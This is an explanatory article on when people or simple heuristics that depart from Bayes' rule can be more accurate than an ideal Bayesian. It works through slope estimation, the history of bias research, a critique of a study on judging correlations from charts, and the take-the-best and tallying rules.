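# When people who depart from Bayes' rule judge more accurately than the ideal Bayesian

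## The Bayesian benchmark and what it means to beat it

An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary reasoner who holds every belief as a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, whenever new data arrive. Since the 1960s psychologists have judged people's reasoning against this standard. When people's answers differed from the ideal Bayesian's, psychologists usually concluded that the people were wrong, and several well-known "cognitive biases" were first identified this way. A smaller body of work reports cases where people who broke the rule, or simple procedures that ignore part of the evidence, came closer to the truth than the Bayesian they were compared with. It is a theorem that under certain conditions nobody can do better on average than the ideal Bayesian, so people can beat it on average only when those conditions don't hold.

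### Bayes' rule in one example

Suppose a researcher measures hours of sleep and test scores in standard units and wants to know how scores change with sleep. The answer is a slope, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 0.4 means that one more unit of sleep goes with 0.4 more units of score.

Before seeing any data, the researcher has a view about the slope, called the prior. Most relationships of this sort have turned out weak, so the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between −0.2 and 0.2. A sample then gives a slope of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2, meaning that samples of this size typically miss the true slope by about 0.2. The likelihood is the probability of these data under each possible true slope. It is highest at 0.4 and falls on both sides.

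Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the belief after the data. For a hypothesis H and data D,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D),

or in words: multiply the prior by the likelihood, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. When both are bell curves, the posterior is a bell curve too, and its mean is an average of the prior mean and the sample value, each weighted by one over its variance. Here both variances are 0.2² = 0.04, so the weights are equal and the posterior mean is 0.2, halfway between 0 and 0.4. The posterior variance is 0.02. A larger sample, with a standard error of 0.1, would have earned four times the weight and pulled the posterior mean up to 0.32.

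### What the rule guarantees

A single-number guess for the slope can be graded by squared error, the square of the distance between the guess and the true slope. Given the data, the expected squared error of any guess is the posterior variance plus the squared distance between the guess and the posterior mean. The guess does not affect the variance, so the best guess is the posterior mean, which makes the distance zero.

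According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the posterior mean is best on average over all the true values and data that might have come up, and also best given the particular data that did. In the example, its average squared error is 0.02, compared with 0.04 for always answering 0 or for using each sample slope as the estimate. For the one sample with a slope of 0.4, either of those guesses has an expected squared error of 0.06.

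The guarantee holds only if the prior and the model are right, meaning that true slopes occur with the frequencies the prior describes and samples scatter around them as the likelihood assumes. Even then, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. If the true slope happens to be 0, someone who ignores the data and answers 0 is more accurate than the Bayesian who answers 0.2. With the numbers above, always answering 0 is closer to the truth than the posterior mean in about 35 per cent of cases, but it is less accurate on average because its errors in the remaining cases are larger.

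### Grading probabilities

Many of the judgements that psychologists study are probabilities rather than slopes, and these need their own measure of accuracy. A scoring rule is a formula that compares a stated probability with what happened. The most common is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no event, it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

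The Brier score is proper, which means that people get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while reporting 0.5 gives 0.25 and reporting 1 gives 0.30. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between p and o, reporting 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting 1 only 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. A contest that uses an improper rule like this one can reward people for overstating their beliefs, and a Bayesian who reports honest posteriors may lose without having reasoned any worse.

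The Brier score is a squared error, so the earlier guarantee applies to it. If the prior and the model are right, no one with the same data can expect a better Brier score than someone who reports the posterior probability.

### Bias and variance

We can also split expected squared error into bias and variance, which is important to the case for simple rules. If we hold the true slope fixed, draw many samples and guess the slope from each, bias is the gap between the true slope and the average guess, and variance is how much the guesses vary from sample to sample. Expected squared error is then bias² + variance. When predicting new observations, we must add a third term for the noise in those observations, which no method can remove.

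The table applies this to the three ways of guessing the slope. The posterior mean is always half the sample slope, so its bias is half the true slope and its variance is a quarter of 0.04.

| True slope | Posterior mean (bias² + variance) | Sample slope at face value | Always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
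| Average over the prior | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The sample slope is unbiased but does worse on average than the posterior mean, because it varies so much from sample to sample. In *Homo Heuristicus*, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) made the same observation with temperatures. They fitted polynomials to samples of 30 daily readings from London. Polynomials of higher degree, which are more flexible, matched the samples better, but predictions of new readings improved only up to degree four and then got worse. In an artificial version where the true pattern was a cubic, a quadratic predicted better than an unbiased polynomial of degree ten, even though the quadratic was biased because it can't match a cubic's shape.

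Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude from this that a mind can gain from biased, specialised heuristics, simple rules of judgement that ignore part of the available information. The argument works against methods that aim at zero bias. It has less force against the ideal Bayesian, who is also biased in this statistical sense, because the prior pulls every estimate toward 0 and lowers variance by enough to make up for the bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* also points out that the simple sum of bias and variance applies to squared error. If every miss counts the same regardless of size, the two combine by multiplication instead.

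### How the benchmark came to define "bias"

In psychology, "bias" usually means a departure from a norm of reasoning, a usage that owes much to the American psychologist Ward Edwards. In the early 1960s, his laboratory at the University of Michigan studied human judgement for the US Air Force. In his final report, *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, Edwards (1965) recalled that people were widely thought to handle information well, but nobody knew how well, mostly because there was no formal model of the proper way to do it. His group used Bayes' theorem as that model and compared people's judgements with its output.

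In the first, complicated experiment, participants weighed four hypotheses given twelve possible observations, with all 48 relevant probabilities on display. Their estimates were consistently too high where the Bayesian posterior was low and too low where it was high, a pattern Edwards called conservatism. It also appeared in the simplest task the group could devise, in which participants saw poker chips drawn from a bag and judged which of two mixtures of red and blue chips the bag contained. The pattern reversed, with estimates becoming too extreme, only when each piece of data was nearly uninformative.

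Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that people need roughly two to five observations to revise their beliefs as far as they should after one. Suppose a bag of red and blue chips is equally likely to be 70 per cent red or 70 per cent blue, and twelve draws give eight reds and four blues. Each red multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by 7/3 and each blue divides them by 7/3, so the odds end at about 30 to 1, a probability of 0.97. On Edwards's estimate, a typical person would put the probability between 0.66 and 0.84. He thought people understood each piece of evidence well enough and went wrong mainly in combining the pieces. This fits the remedy he had proposed to the Air Force, in which people judge how probable each hypothesis makes the data and a machine applies Bayes' rule.

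Edwards's conclusion was still fairly flattering, and others shared it. In *Kahneman, Tversky, and Kahneman-Tversky* (2024), the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird recalls that his profession took rationality for granted and regarded people as Bayesians who were just a little too cautious. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, ended that consensus. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), their best-known article, argued that people replace the Bayesian calculation with something easier, such as asking how closely a case resembles a stereotype, rather than carrying it out too cautiously.

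In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of engineers and lawyers. One set of participants heard that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other heard that it had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that any given sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first condition. The two sets gave essentially the same answers, which Tversky and Kahneman called a "sharp violation of Bayes' rule". They also said that heuristics are generally quite useful, but their work became famous for the errors.

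These failings are nearly opposite, since Edwards's participants clung to their prior, while Tversky and Kahneman's hardly used theirs. Both programmes judged people mainly against Bayes' rule rather than by how often they turned out to be right. The difference hardly matters with poker chips, because the experimenter filled the bag. The prior and the model are known to be correct, so anyone who strays from the posterior will lose accuracy on average. Outside the laboratory, people can't be sure that the prior and the model are correct. Edwards himself wrote in 1965 that it is almost impossible to determine the correct probabilities in a real-world setting.

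Dissent came from two directions. As early as the 1950s, Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and computer science, asked for a standard suited to creatures with limited information and limited powers of calculation, an idea he named bounded rationality. His favourite illustration was chess, where exact calculation would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon did not at first reject the ideal as a norm, but he doubted that anyone could follow it.

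Gerd Gigerenzer, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, went further and attacked the norm itself. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the so-called errors do not violate probability theory, because researchers had judged everybody by one narrow reading of it. He later added that simple rules can be more accurate than elaborate ones, so a strategy should be judged by how well it does in the environment where people use it (ecological rationality). In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) draws support from an unexpected source, Leonard Savage, the statistician who supplied the axioms for much of modern Bayesian decision theory. Savage thought the theory was binding only in "small worlds", where every possible state of affairs and every consequence is known in advance. Gigerenzer describes himself as a contestant in this dispute,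 not an observer, which is a reason to read his history with some caution. But the small-world restriction he identifies is real, and it is closely related to the condition on the guarantee.

The dispute is partly about whether to judge people by coherence or accuracy. A person is coherent if their probabilities fit together as the axioms require, and accurate if they get the right answer. A reasoner with a foolish prior can be perfectly coherent but reliably wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can meet either standard without the other, and that meeting one may even make the other harder to meet.

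### What "beating Bayes" can mean

Claims that people outdo the ideal Bayesian concern accuracy or some other kind of success, and they cover at least five different situations.

- Someone may win on cases picked out afterwards. Collect only the data sets in which the true slope turned out to be 0, and the person who always answers 0 has a perfect record. The guarantee is untouched, since it never promised a win in every case. How the cases were chosen is decisive here. Choosing them by something visible in the data does no harm, because the posterior mean is also best given the data. Choosing them by the truth, which the Bayesian could not see, can produce a winner of any kind.

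- The Bayesian may have the wrong prior or the wrong model. Let true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.05 while the Bayesian goes on assuming 0.2. The average squared error of the posterior mean is now 0.0106, and always answering 0 costs only 0.0025, less than a quarter as much. A Bayesian with the right prior would win the lead back, though barely, at 0.0024. Whether this rescues the ideal depends on whether anyone could have known the right prior beforehand. The worse version is a misspecified model, a set of hypotheses that does not contain the true process at all, for then no amount of data will lead the Bayesian to the truth.

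- The rule may be exact and its inputs noisy. Imagine that the Bayesian misreads each sample slope by about 0.2 and makes no allowance for it. Going halfway to the misread value gives an average squared error of 0.030. A more sluggish person who makes the same misreadings but goes only a third of the way gets 0.027. Judged by the textbook calculation that person updates too little, and yet a third is exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes once the misreading is part of the model. Noise inside the mind can have a similar effect: if every extra step of a calculation adds some error, a cruder rule with fewer steps may finish closer to the truth.

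- The loser may never have been Bayesian. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that simply counting the cues in favour of each option predicted better, averaged over 20 data sets, than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting cues, and that take-the-best, which decides on a single cue, did better still. Ordinary regression uses no prior. In the sleep example it corresponds to reporting the sample slope of 0.4 as it stands, and the ideal Bayesian beats that as well.

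- The contest may be about something other than accuracy. Savage gave the example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Anyone who guesses and moves on has done better in money and time, and defenders of resource rationality, who count the cost of thinking as part of the problem, would call the guess rational. The choice of score can also decide the matter. Where fewer than 3 per cent of card transactions are fraudulent, a method that passes every transaction is right more than 97 per cent of the time, and it never catches a thief.

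## Judging a correlation from a small chart

A chart with only 15 points can slope clearly upward even when the two quantities are unrelated. Researchers in data visualisation have mostly used Bayes' rule to work out how far such a chart should change a viewer's mind. Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024), in *Trust Your Gut*, instead compared viewers' judgments with the truth. They found that people were less accurate than Bayesian agents overall but more accurate when the chart was misleading. How much this shows depends on how one measures accuracy and where the "truth" came from.

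### Rating charts by closeness to Bayes

The earlier approach goes back to Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*. They asked 50 people to guess what proportion of women in the tech industry feel that mental health often affects their work, and to say how sure they were. The researchers used these answers to fit a prior. The participants then saw a survey result as a grid of icons and answered again. Only two of the 50 were within about 1 per cent of the Bayesian answer. Another 22 moved too far towards the data, 17 stayed too close to their prior, and nine ended up further from the data than they had started. But when averaged together, the 50 answers came close to the Bayesian posterior.

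People did much worse with very large samples. In a follow-up, Kim and colleagues compared a survey of 158 people with a study of 750,000 and calculated the sample size that would have justified each change of belief. The median calculated size was about 41 for the small survey and 52 for the large study. Kim and colleagues proposed choosing between chart designs by how close viewers come to their own Bayesian posteriors, and found that animating a chart to show how the result might have varied brought viewers closer.

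*A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (Karduni, Markant and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to correlations. Before and after seeing a chart, participants rotated a line to show the relationship they expected and widened a cone around it to show their uncertainty. A Bayesian agent with no prior opinion matched their final answers better than one that started from each participant's own prior, so the charts had moved people further than Bayes' rule allowed. When the chart itself included a cone of plausible slopes, people moved less in response to data that contradicted them, and the two agents matched their answers about equally well.

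Another way to rate a chart is to compare what a rational agent could earn with and without reading it, as *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) does. In one planned experiment of 40 trials, reading the charts would add less than a tenth to what the agent could earn by always choosing the same action. Participants in such an experiment have little reason to look closely, so a poor match with the rational agent may reflect low stakes as much as poor reasoning.

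All of these methods rate viewers against the rational agent's answer. If a chance pattern in a small sample misleads the Bayesian, a viewer who ignores the pattern gets a worse rating than one who follows it. Because of this objection, Koonchanok and colleagues measured distance from the truth instead.

### Sharks and ice cream

Koonchanok and colleagues give the example of a data set in which shark attacks rise with the number of ice cream cones sold. A Bayesian who expected no relationship will now believe in a positive one, but a person might instead become surer than before that there is no relationship. The researchers argue that this response, called null-belief reinforcement, can protect people from false discoveries, even though it looks irrational because the belief grows stronger after evidence against it.

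The example is flawed because ice cream sales and shark attacks do tend to rise together. Hot weather brings people to the beach and makes them want ice cream. In *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?* (2021), Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who worked on several of these studies, uses the same pair as an example of things that vary together. The experiments asked about correlation, so someone who concluded that the two are uncorrelated would be wrong, even though ice cream does not cause shark attacks. A better example is a question that Koonchanok and colleagues actually used, about the lengths of people's first and last names.

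### The first experiment

In the first experiment, 222 US residents recruited online each answered 24 questions, such as how time spent on social media relates to hours of sleep. The correct answer was a positive relationship for six questions, a negative relationship for six, and no relationship for 12.

For each question, participants first used two sliders to set the slope they thought most likely, from −1 to 1, and their uncertainty about it. Made-up data on the screen changed to show them what their belief implied. They then saw a sample of 7, 15 or 30 points drawn from a model with a known slope. A third of the participants saw scatterplots, a third bar charts and a third icon arrays, which show each data point as a coloured symbol. The instructions warned that samples could be noisy, especially small ones. After rating how reliable the sample looked, participants reset the sliders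 to show what they now believed.

Two simulated Bayesian agents received the same samples. The informed agent started from the participant's own prior, as set on the sliders. The flat-prior agent started with every slope equally likely, so its estimates depended only on the sample.

Koonchanok and colleagues also measured how misleading each sample was. They took the correlation in the sample and subtracted the average correlation in 10,000 simulated samples from the same model. If two quantities are unrelated, that average is close to zero, so a sample with a correlation of 0.4 deviates by about 0.4.

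The table gives the main results for the slope. Errors are percentages of the slider's range, so one point is 0.02 of slope.

| | People | Informed agent | Flat-prior agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, with its sign | −1.36 | −1.02 | 0.34 |
| Spread of errors (standard deviation) | 13.9 | 9.83 | 4.21 |
| Shift in error per unit of sample deviation | 14.3 | 18.8 | 31.4 |

The flat-prior agent had the smallest average error and the smallest spread. Koonchanok and colleagues had expected the informed agent to do better, and they took this to mean that the participants' priors were less reliable than the samples. They base their claim about people on the last row, which shows that misleading samples pulled people's answers away from the truth less than they pulled the agents' answers.

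They then estimated how close people came to the truth compared with each agent. For a sample with no deviation, the informed agent was 2.13 times closer than people were, and the flat-prior agent was 3.82 times closer. At a deviation of 0.2, which 40.7 per cent of samples reached or exceeded, people were about as close as the informed agent and 2.97 times closer than the flat-prior agent. At 0.4, which 14 per cent of samples reached, people were 1.73 times closer than the informed agent and 4.04 times closer than the flat-prior agent.

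People did not judge uncertainty well. According to Koonchanok and colleagues, participants were overconfident by 33.1 per cent of that slider's range and the informed agent by 24.7 per cent, while the flat-prior agent was underconfident by 9.15 per cent. Under the formula printed in the article, however, a positive number would mean underconfidence. The description in words is more plausible, because adding a prior to the data should generally make an agent more certain.

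### Average answers and individual answers

The average errors in the table are signed, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one person guesses a slope 0.3 too high and another guesses 0.3 too low, their average error is zero, though neither is close. The factors of 1.73 and 4.04 have the same problem, because they appear to compare the average error the statistical model predicts for people with the one it predicts for each agent. Koonchanok and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may be further from the truth even when people collectively resist misleading samples.

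Anyone deciding whether to trust a single analyst also needs to count the spread. The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the typical size of an error, the root-mean-square error:

typical error ≈ √[(shift per unit × deviation)² + spread²].

This adds the squared pull of the sample to the variance, much as expected squared error adds squared bias to variance. The figures below come from that calculation; Koonchanok and colleagues did not report them.

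| Deviation of the sample | One person | Informed agent | Flat-prior agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 14.2 | 10.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.4 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 25.5 |

At a deviation of 0.4, where the reported human advantage is 1.73 and 4.04 times, a single person is still less accurate than either agent. The person becomes more accurate than the flat-prior agent at about 0.47, and more accurate than the informed agent only at about 0.8. Samples with a deviation of 0.8 are rare. If two quantities are unrelated and follow bell curves, a sample of seven points has a correlation beyond ±0.8 about 3 per cent of the time, and samples of 15 or 30 points almost never do.

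This estimate is crude because it ignores the small average errors, treats the spread as the same at every deviation, and combines three kinds of chart. People who saw scatterplots had a spread of 12.3 and were a little less sensitive to misleading samples, at 13.8. If the informed agent's figures were the same for scatterplots as overall, a person would become more accurate than the agent at a deviation of about 0.6 instead of 0.8. Even so, the gain for an individual is much smaller, and starts at a much larger deviation, than the published factors suggest.

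People who saw icon arrays had the smallest average error of the three groups, −0.49, which was closer to zero than the informed agent's −1.18. Koonchanok and colleagues concluded that people were most accurate with icon arrays. But that group's answers also had the widest spread, 16.7, so an individual answer from it was probably less reliable than one from either of the other groups.

### Samples that are misleading only in hindsight

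Sorting samples by deviation requires knowing the true relationship, and an analyst who already knew it would not need the samples.

Sorting samples by how far they miss the true slope makes even a perfect Bayesian look beatable. In the earlier made-up case of sleep and test scores, samples typically miss the true slope by about 0.2, and the Bayesian's estimate is halfway from 0 to the sample slope. A more stubborn person might go only a third of the way. Over all samples, the Bayesian has the lower average squared error, 0.020 against 0.022. But among samples that miss by 0.4, the stubborn person's is lower, 0.036 against 0.050. The stubborn person is more accurate on average whenever the sample misses by more than about 0.24, which happens in nearly a quarter of samples.

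If people respond less to data than the Bayesian does, they will look better on misleading samples and worse on representative ones, even if the Bayesian has made no mistake. Koonchanok and colleagues found this pattern. It is good evidence that people responded less to the data, but it can't show that responding less is a better policy.

A fairer test would sort samples by something an analyst can see, such as their size. On the smallest samples, where Koonchanok and colleagues thought intuition would help most, people's average error was −1.55, against −1.19 for the informed agent and 0.82 for the flat-prior agent. These are signed averages too, so they can't show who was more accurate, but they give no sign that people were. Koonchanok and Reda (2024) reported an earlier version of the study, with 74 participants, in *Could Humans Outshine AI in Visual Data Analysis?* They say that the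 machines remained more accurate overall because misleading samples are less common, and that it is hard to tell in advance how extreme a new sample is.

If an analyst's expectations are good, a sample that lies far from them is more likely to be misleading, which gives the analyst one useful clue. The informed Bayesian already uses this clue, because its prior moves its estimate from a surprising sample back towards what the participant expected. To judge more accurately than the informed Bayesian with the same clue, people must either know something they did not put into the sliders or combine the prior and the data better than it did.

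### When common opinion is the truth

People may well have known something that the sliders did not capture, because Koonchanok and colleagues defined the truth by what people believed. They asked 61 crowd workers about each relationship and used the average answer as the true slope, instead of measuring, for example, how social media use relates to sleep. The true slope was −0.422 for social media and sleep and 0.03 for first and last names.

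This design made the task possible to control, but it also favored people who stuck to common opinion. Someone who ignored every chart and always gave the average opinion of those 61 workers would have had an error of zero. Participants could not do this perfectly, but they came from much the same public, so their first guesses would often have been close. In the real world, common opinion about a relationship can be wrong, and then sticking to it would keep people from finding out.

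The results fit this explanation. Koonchanok and colleagues divided the questions by how much the 61 workers had agreed with each other. A unit of sample deviation shifted people's errors by 10.6 points on high-agreement questions and 18.0 points on low-agreement ones. Many answers to the high-agreement questions had almost no error even when the sample was misleading. Karduni and colleagues had included a baseline agent that repeated each participant's prior. A similar baseline would have shown how much of people's success came from keeping their first guess, but the main analysis of *Trust Your Gut* compares people only with the two agents that learned from the sample.

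A better-specified Bayesian model would account for where the truth came from. It would estimate how far one person's opinion usually lies from the average, give the prior more weight on questions where people agree, and give 30 data points more weight than seven. Participants made both adjustments. A unit of deviation shifted their errors by 9.4 points with the smallest samples, 13.3 with medium ones and 20.2 with the largest. In the earlier version of the study, Koonchanok and Reda report that the agents' sensitivity hardly changed with either agreement or sample size. That is reasonable for an agent with a flat prior but odd for one with an informative prior, which suggests that the informed agent was not the strongest Bayesian model available for comparison.

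The agents may also have trusted every sample too much. In the published model, each sample's slope is drawn at random from a bell curve around the true slope, and the points then scatter around the sample's slope. Even a sample of a thousand points would leave some doubt about the true slope, because all the points come from a single draw. The agents would have been overconfident if their likelihood allowed for the scatter of the points but not for the variation in slope between samples. People who updated less than the agents would then have been closer to the correct Bayesian answer.

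Koonchanok and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether shared knowledge helps people more when the data are less certain. The 148 participants saw only scatterplots. Compared with the first experiment, the extra variation in the slope was half as large in half of the trials and twice as large in the rest. The researchers predicted that people would narrow the gap with the agents when uncertainty was high, and that shared opinion would help most then.

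Neither prediction held. The informed agent was 2.04 times closer to the truth than people were at low uncertainty and 1.89 times closer at high uncertainty, which is practically the same gap. The flat-prior agent was 11.7 and 13.3 times closer. These last two ratios are very imprecise (the interval for the first runs from 5 to 122), as expected when dividing by an average error close to zero.

People resisted misleading samples better when opinions agreed and when uncertainty was low. A unit of deviation shifted their errors by 23.8 points with low agreement and high uncertainty, and by 10.0 points with high agreement and low uncertainty. But the two effects added together, and a statistical model without an interaction between them fitted better. Koonchanok and colleagues concluded that people were not using social knowledge to make up for uncertain data.

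### How weak evidence can strengthen belief in zero

Null-belief reinforcement itself need not break Bayes' rule. Whether it does depends on the shape of the prior.

The informed agent's prior was a single bell curve, because the sliders let participants set only a centre and a width. With a bell curve centred on 0, a positive sample always moves the best guess above 0. The curve also gives no probability to a slope of exactly 0, so the agent can't become more confident that there is no relationship.

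People may instead believe that there is probably no relationship, but that if there is one, it could be fairly large. Statisticians represent this belief with a spike-and-slab prior, which puts some probability on exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the rest over other values (the slab). Suppose the spike has probability 0.5 and the slab is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A sample gives a slope of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2.

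If the true slope is 0, sample slopes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the height of this curve at 0.2 is 1.21. If the true slope comes from the slab, sample slopes vary more, because both the true slope and the sampling error vary. Their standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.54, and the height of that curve at 0.2 is only 0.69. The data are therefore 1.21/0.69, or about 1.75, times as probable if there is no relationship. Since the two possibilities started out equally likely, the posterior probability of zero is

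1.75 / (1.75 + 1) ≈ 0.64.

The chart slopes upward, yet the Bayesian has become more confident that there is no relationship. The slope of 0.2 is one standard error from 0, so sampling error can easily produce it. A real relationship would often have produced a steeper slope, upward or downward.

The effect disappears when the evidence gets stronger. A sample slope of about 0.3 leaves the probability that the true slope is zero at 0.5, and a sample slope of 0.4 lowers it to 0.32. After a sample slope of 0.2, the best single guess for the true slope rises from 0 to about 0.06, because the slab still has a 36 per cent chance of being right. A person with this prior could therefore reasonably become more confident that the slope is zero and still give a slightly positive number as their best guess.

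Campbell and Gustafson (2022), in *Defining a credible interval is not always possible with "point-null" priors*, consider a result with a p-value of 0.04, which a conventional test would count as statistically significant evidence against zero. Yet with 100 observations and a slab that has a standard deviation of 1, their numbers imply that the probability of exactly zero rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. If the sample grows while the p-value stays the same, that probability approaches 1. Statisticians call this conflict between the conventional test and the Bayesian calculation the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

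Statisticians disagree about whether anyone should have a spike at zero in their prior. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) quotes Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin, who argued that realistic priors in social science do not have one, and Adrian Raftery, who replied that social scientists are prepared to act as if their priors do. Gelman and Rubin have a point, since almost any two things people measure are at least slightly related. But the effect remains if a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03 replaces the spike, because the probability that the slope comes from the narrow curve still rises to 0.64.

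Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021) had already used this kind of prior in a chart benchmark. In *Causal Support*, they showed people data on whether a treatment prevents a disease and asked them to divide 100 votes between "it has an effect" and "it has no effect". Their Bayesian benchmark gave each explanation a prior probability of 50 per cent and fixed the effect at exactly zero under the second, so weak data could raise the probability that the treatment did nothing.

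Compared with this benchmark, the 408 participants in their main analysis still responded far too little to the evidence overall, and with most charts they responded more strongly to evidence against the treatment than for it. When the data favoured neither explanation, most groups gave the treatment well under half of their votes. So people can be more sceptical than a Bayesian who starts at 50 per cent. A Bayesian who started out doubting the treatment would also have given it fewer votes, but the experimenters had told participants not to consider either explanation more likely beforehand.

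It is less clear how often people reinforce a null belief. Koonchanok and colleagues introduce the idea with the shark example, but they do not report how many participants did it. They found that people on average moved towards misleading samples, though less than the agents did. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 50 people moved away from the data, which is closer to the idea, but they were estimating a proportion and had no belief in zero to reinforce.

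A spike could explain some of the resistance that Koonchanok and colleagues saw, but probably not all of it. In the example above, a sample slope of 0.2 moves the best guess only 31 per cent of the way to the data, compared with 58 per cent for a slope of 0.4 and 86 per cent for a slope of 0.8. Someone with this prior should therefore discount weak patterns and largely accept strong ones. If people resisted strong patterns in samples of 30 points as much as weak ones, something other than the spike would have to explain it.

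One possible reason is that people don't trust the data. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026) showed scatterplots to 60 people online and ten in person. A trend and a set of clusters were about equally visible in the scatterplots. They labelled some charts with pairs of variables that most people think are causally linked, such as study time and grades, and others with pairs that most people think are not. When a pattern conflicted with their beliefs about causes, participants often explained it away by suggesting a hidden third variable or a biased sample.

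Suspecting a biased sample can be good Bayesian reasoning too. A surprising chart is evidence about the world, but also evidence that something went wrong in collecting the data, and a full Bayesian model would include both. Hullman makes a related point about the experiments with Kale and Wu, where participants had to treat the listed explanations as the only possible ones. Hullman doubts that anyone shown data on sharks and ice cream would feel sure of having thought of every explanation. In *Trust Your Gut*, however, every sample really was drawn from the model, so suspecting a biased sample was a mistake, even when it led people to a more accurate answer.

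### The case for keeping the analyst's intuition

Koonchanok and colleagues conclude that software for data analysis should not try to make people behave like Bayesians in every case, because people's reluctance to believe odd patterns can prevent false discoveries. For example, an analyst may be justified in giving little weight to a chart that shows a rise in sales the analyst finds implausible. The researchers suggest leaving large data sets to statistical agents and small, unreliable ones to people who have good intuitions about the subject.

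Koonchanok and colleagues qualify this in several ways. Intuition helps only when it is good, and some biases lead people badly wrong, especially when they have an incentive to find a positive result. Earlier research found that analysts often see effects that do not exist, the opposite of the scepticism reported here. The participants were probably not experts, the largest sample had only 30 points, and the questions concerned common knowledge rather than disputed or specialised topics. Dividing the work by how misleading the data are would also require a way to predict that beforehand.

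The informed agent was probably more accurate than a typical individual on all but the most misleading samples, so the case for leaving small samples to people alone is weak. There is a stronger case for using people's knowledge, which protected them from misleading samples on questions where they agreed. The agent received only part of that knowledge through the sliders. A prior with a spike at zero, or one that accounted for how widely people agree, might have captured more of it.

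Averaging several people's answers could also help, because much of the individual error was scatter, which averaging reduces. Koonchanok and colleagues attribute the scatter partly to people misreading the charts and setting the sliders imprecisely. They also cite their earlier work, in which analysts made fewer false discoveries when they had to state their expectations before seeing the data. An expectation stated in advance is a prior, so this approach uses people's scepticism without asking them to depart from Bayes' rule.

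## Comparing two objects by one cue or by counting cues

Simple rules of judgement have had their best-known successes with questions such as which of two cities is larger or which of two houses costs more. The rules use cues, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top league. Take-the-best decides by the single best cue on which the two objects differ, while tallying counts the cues in favour of each object. Both ignore most of what a statistician would use. On average, both predicted better than multiple regression, which uses no prior, but the Bayesian methods that researchers later tried on the same data did better than the simple rules.

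### Two rules and five cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced take-the-best in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996) and tested it on the populations of German cities. The table shows five of their cities and three of their cues.

| City | Population | Exposition site | Top-league soccer team | State capital | Cues in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 1,652,363 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
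| Cologne | 953,551 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Essen | 626,973 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Bremen | 551,219 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| Duisburg | 535,447 | no | no | no | 0 |

A cue distinguishes two cities if one has the feature and the other does not. Its validity is the share of those pairs in which it points to the larger city:

validity = right / (right + wrong).

The exposition cue distinguishes six pairs, because Hamburg, Cologne and Essen can each be compared with Bremen and Duisburg. It is right every time, so its validity is 6/6. The soccer cue also distinguishes six pairs but is wrong about Bremen and Essen, so its validity is 5/6. The capital cue is right in four pairs out of six, because it wrongly ranks Bremen above Cologne and Essen.

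To use take-the-best, a person checks the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one that distinguishes the two cities, and chooses the city it favours. Cologne and Essen have both been exposition sites, so the first cue does not help. The second does, because only Cologne has a top-league team, so the answer is Cologne. If no cue distinguishes the cities, the person guesses. (The original version has a preliminary step for cases where the person has heard of only one of the two cities.)

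To use tallying, the person compares the numbers in the last column. The two rules disagree about Essen and Bremen. Take-the-best stops at the exposition cue and gives Essen, which is correct. Tallying gives Bremen, by two cues to one. Over all ten pairs, take-the-best is right every time. Tallying is right eight times and wrong once, and the person has to guess between Cologne and Bremen.

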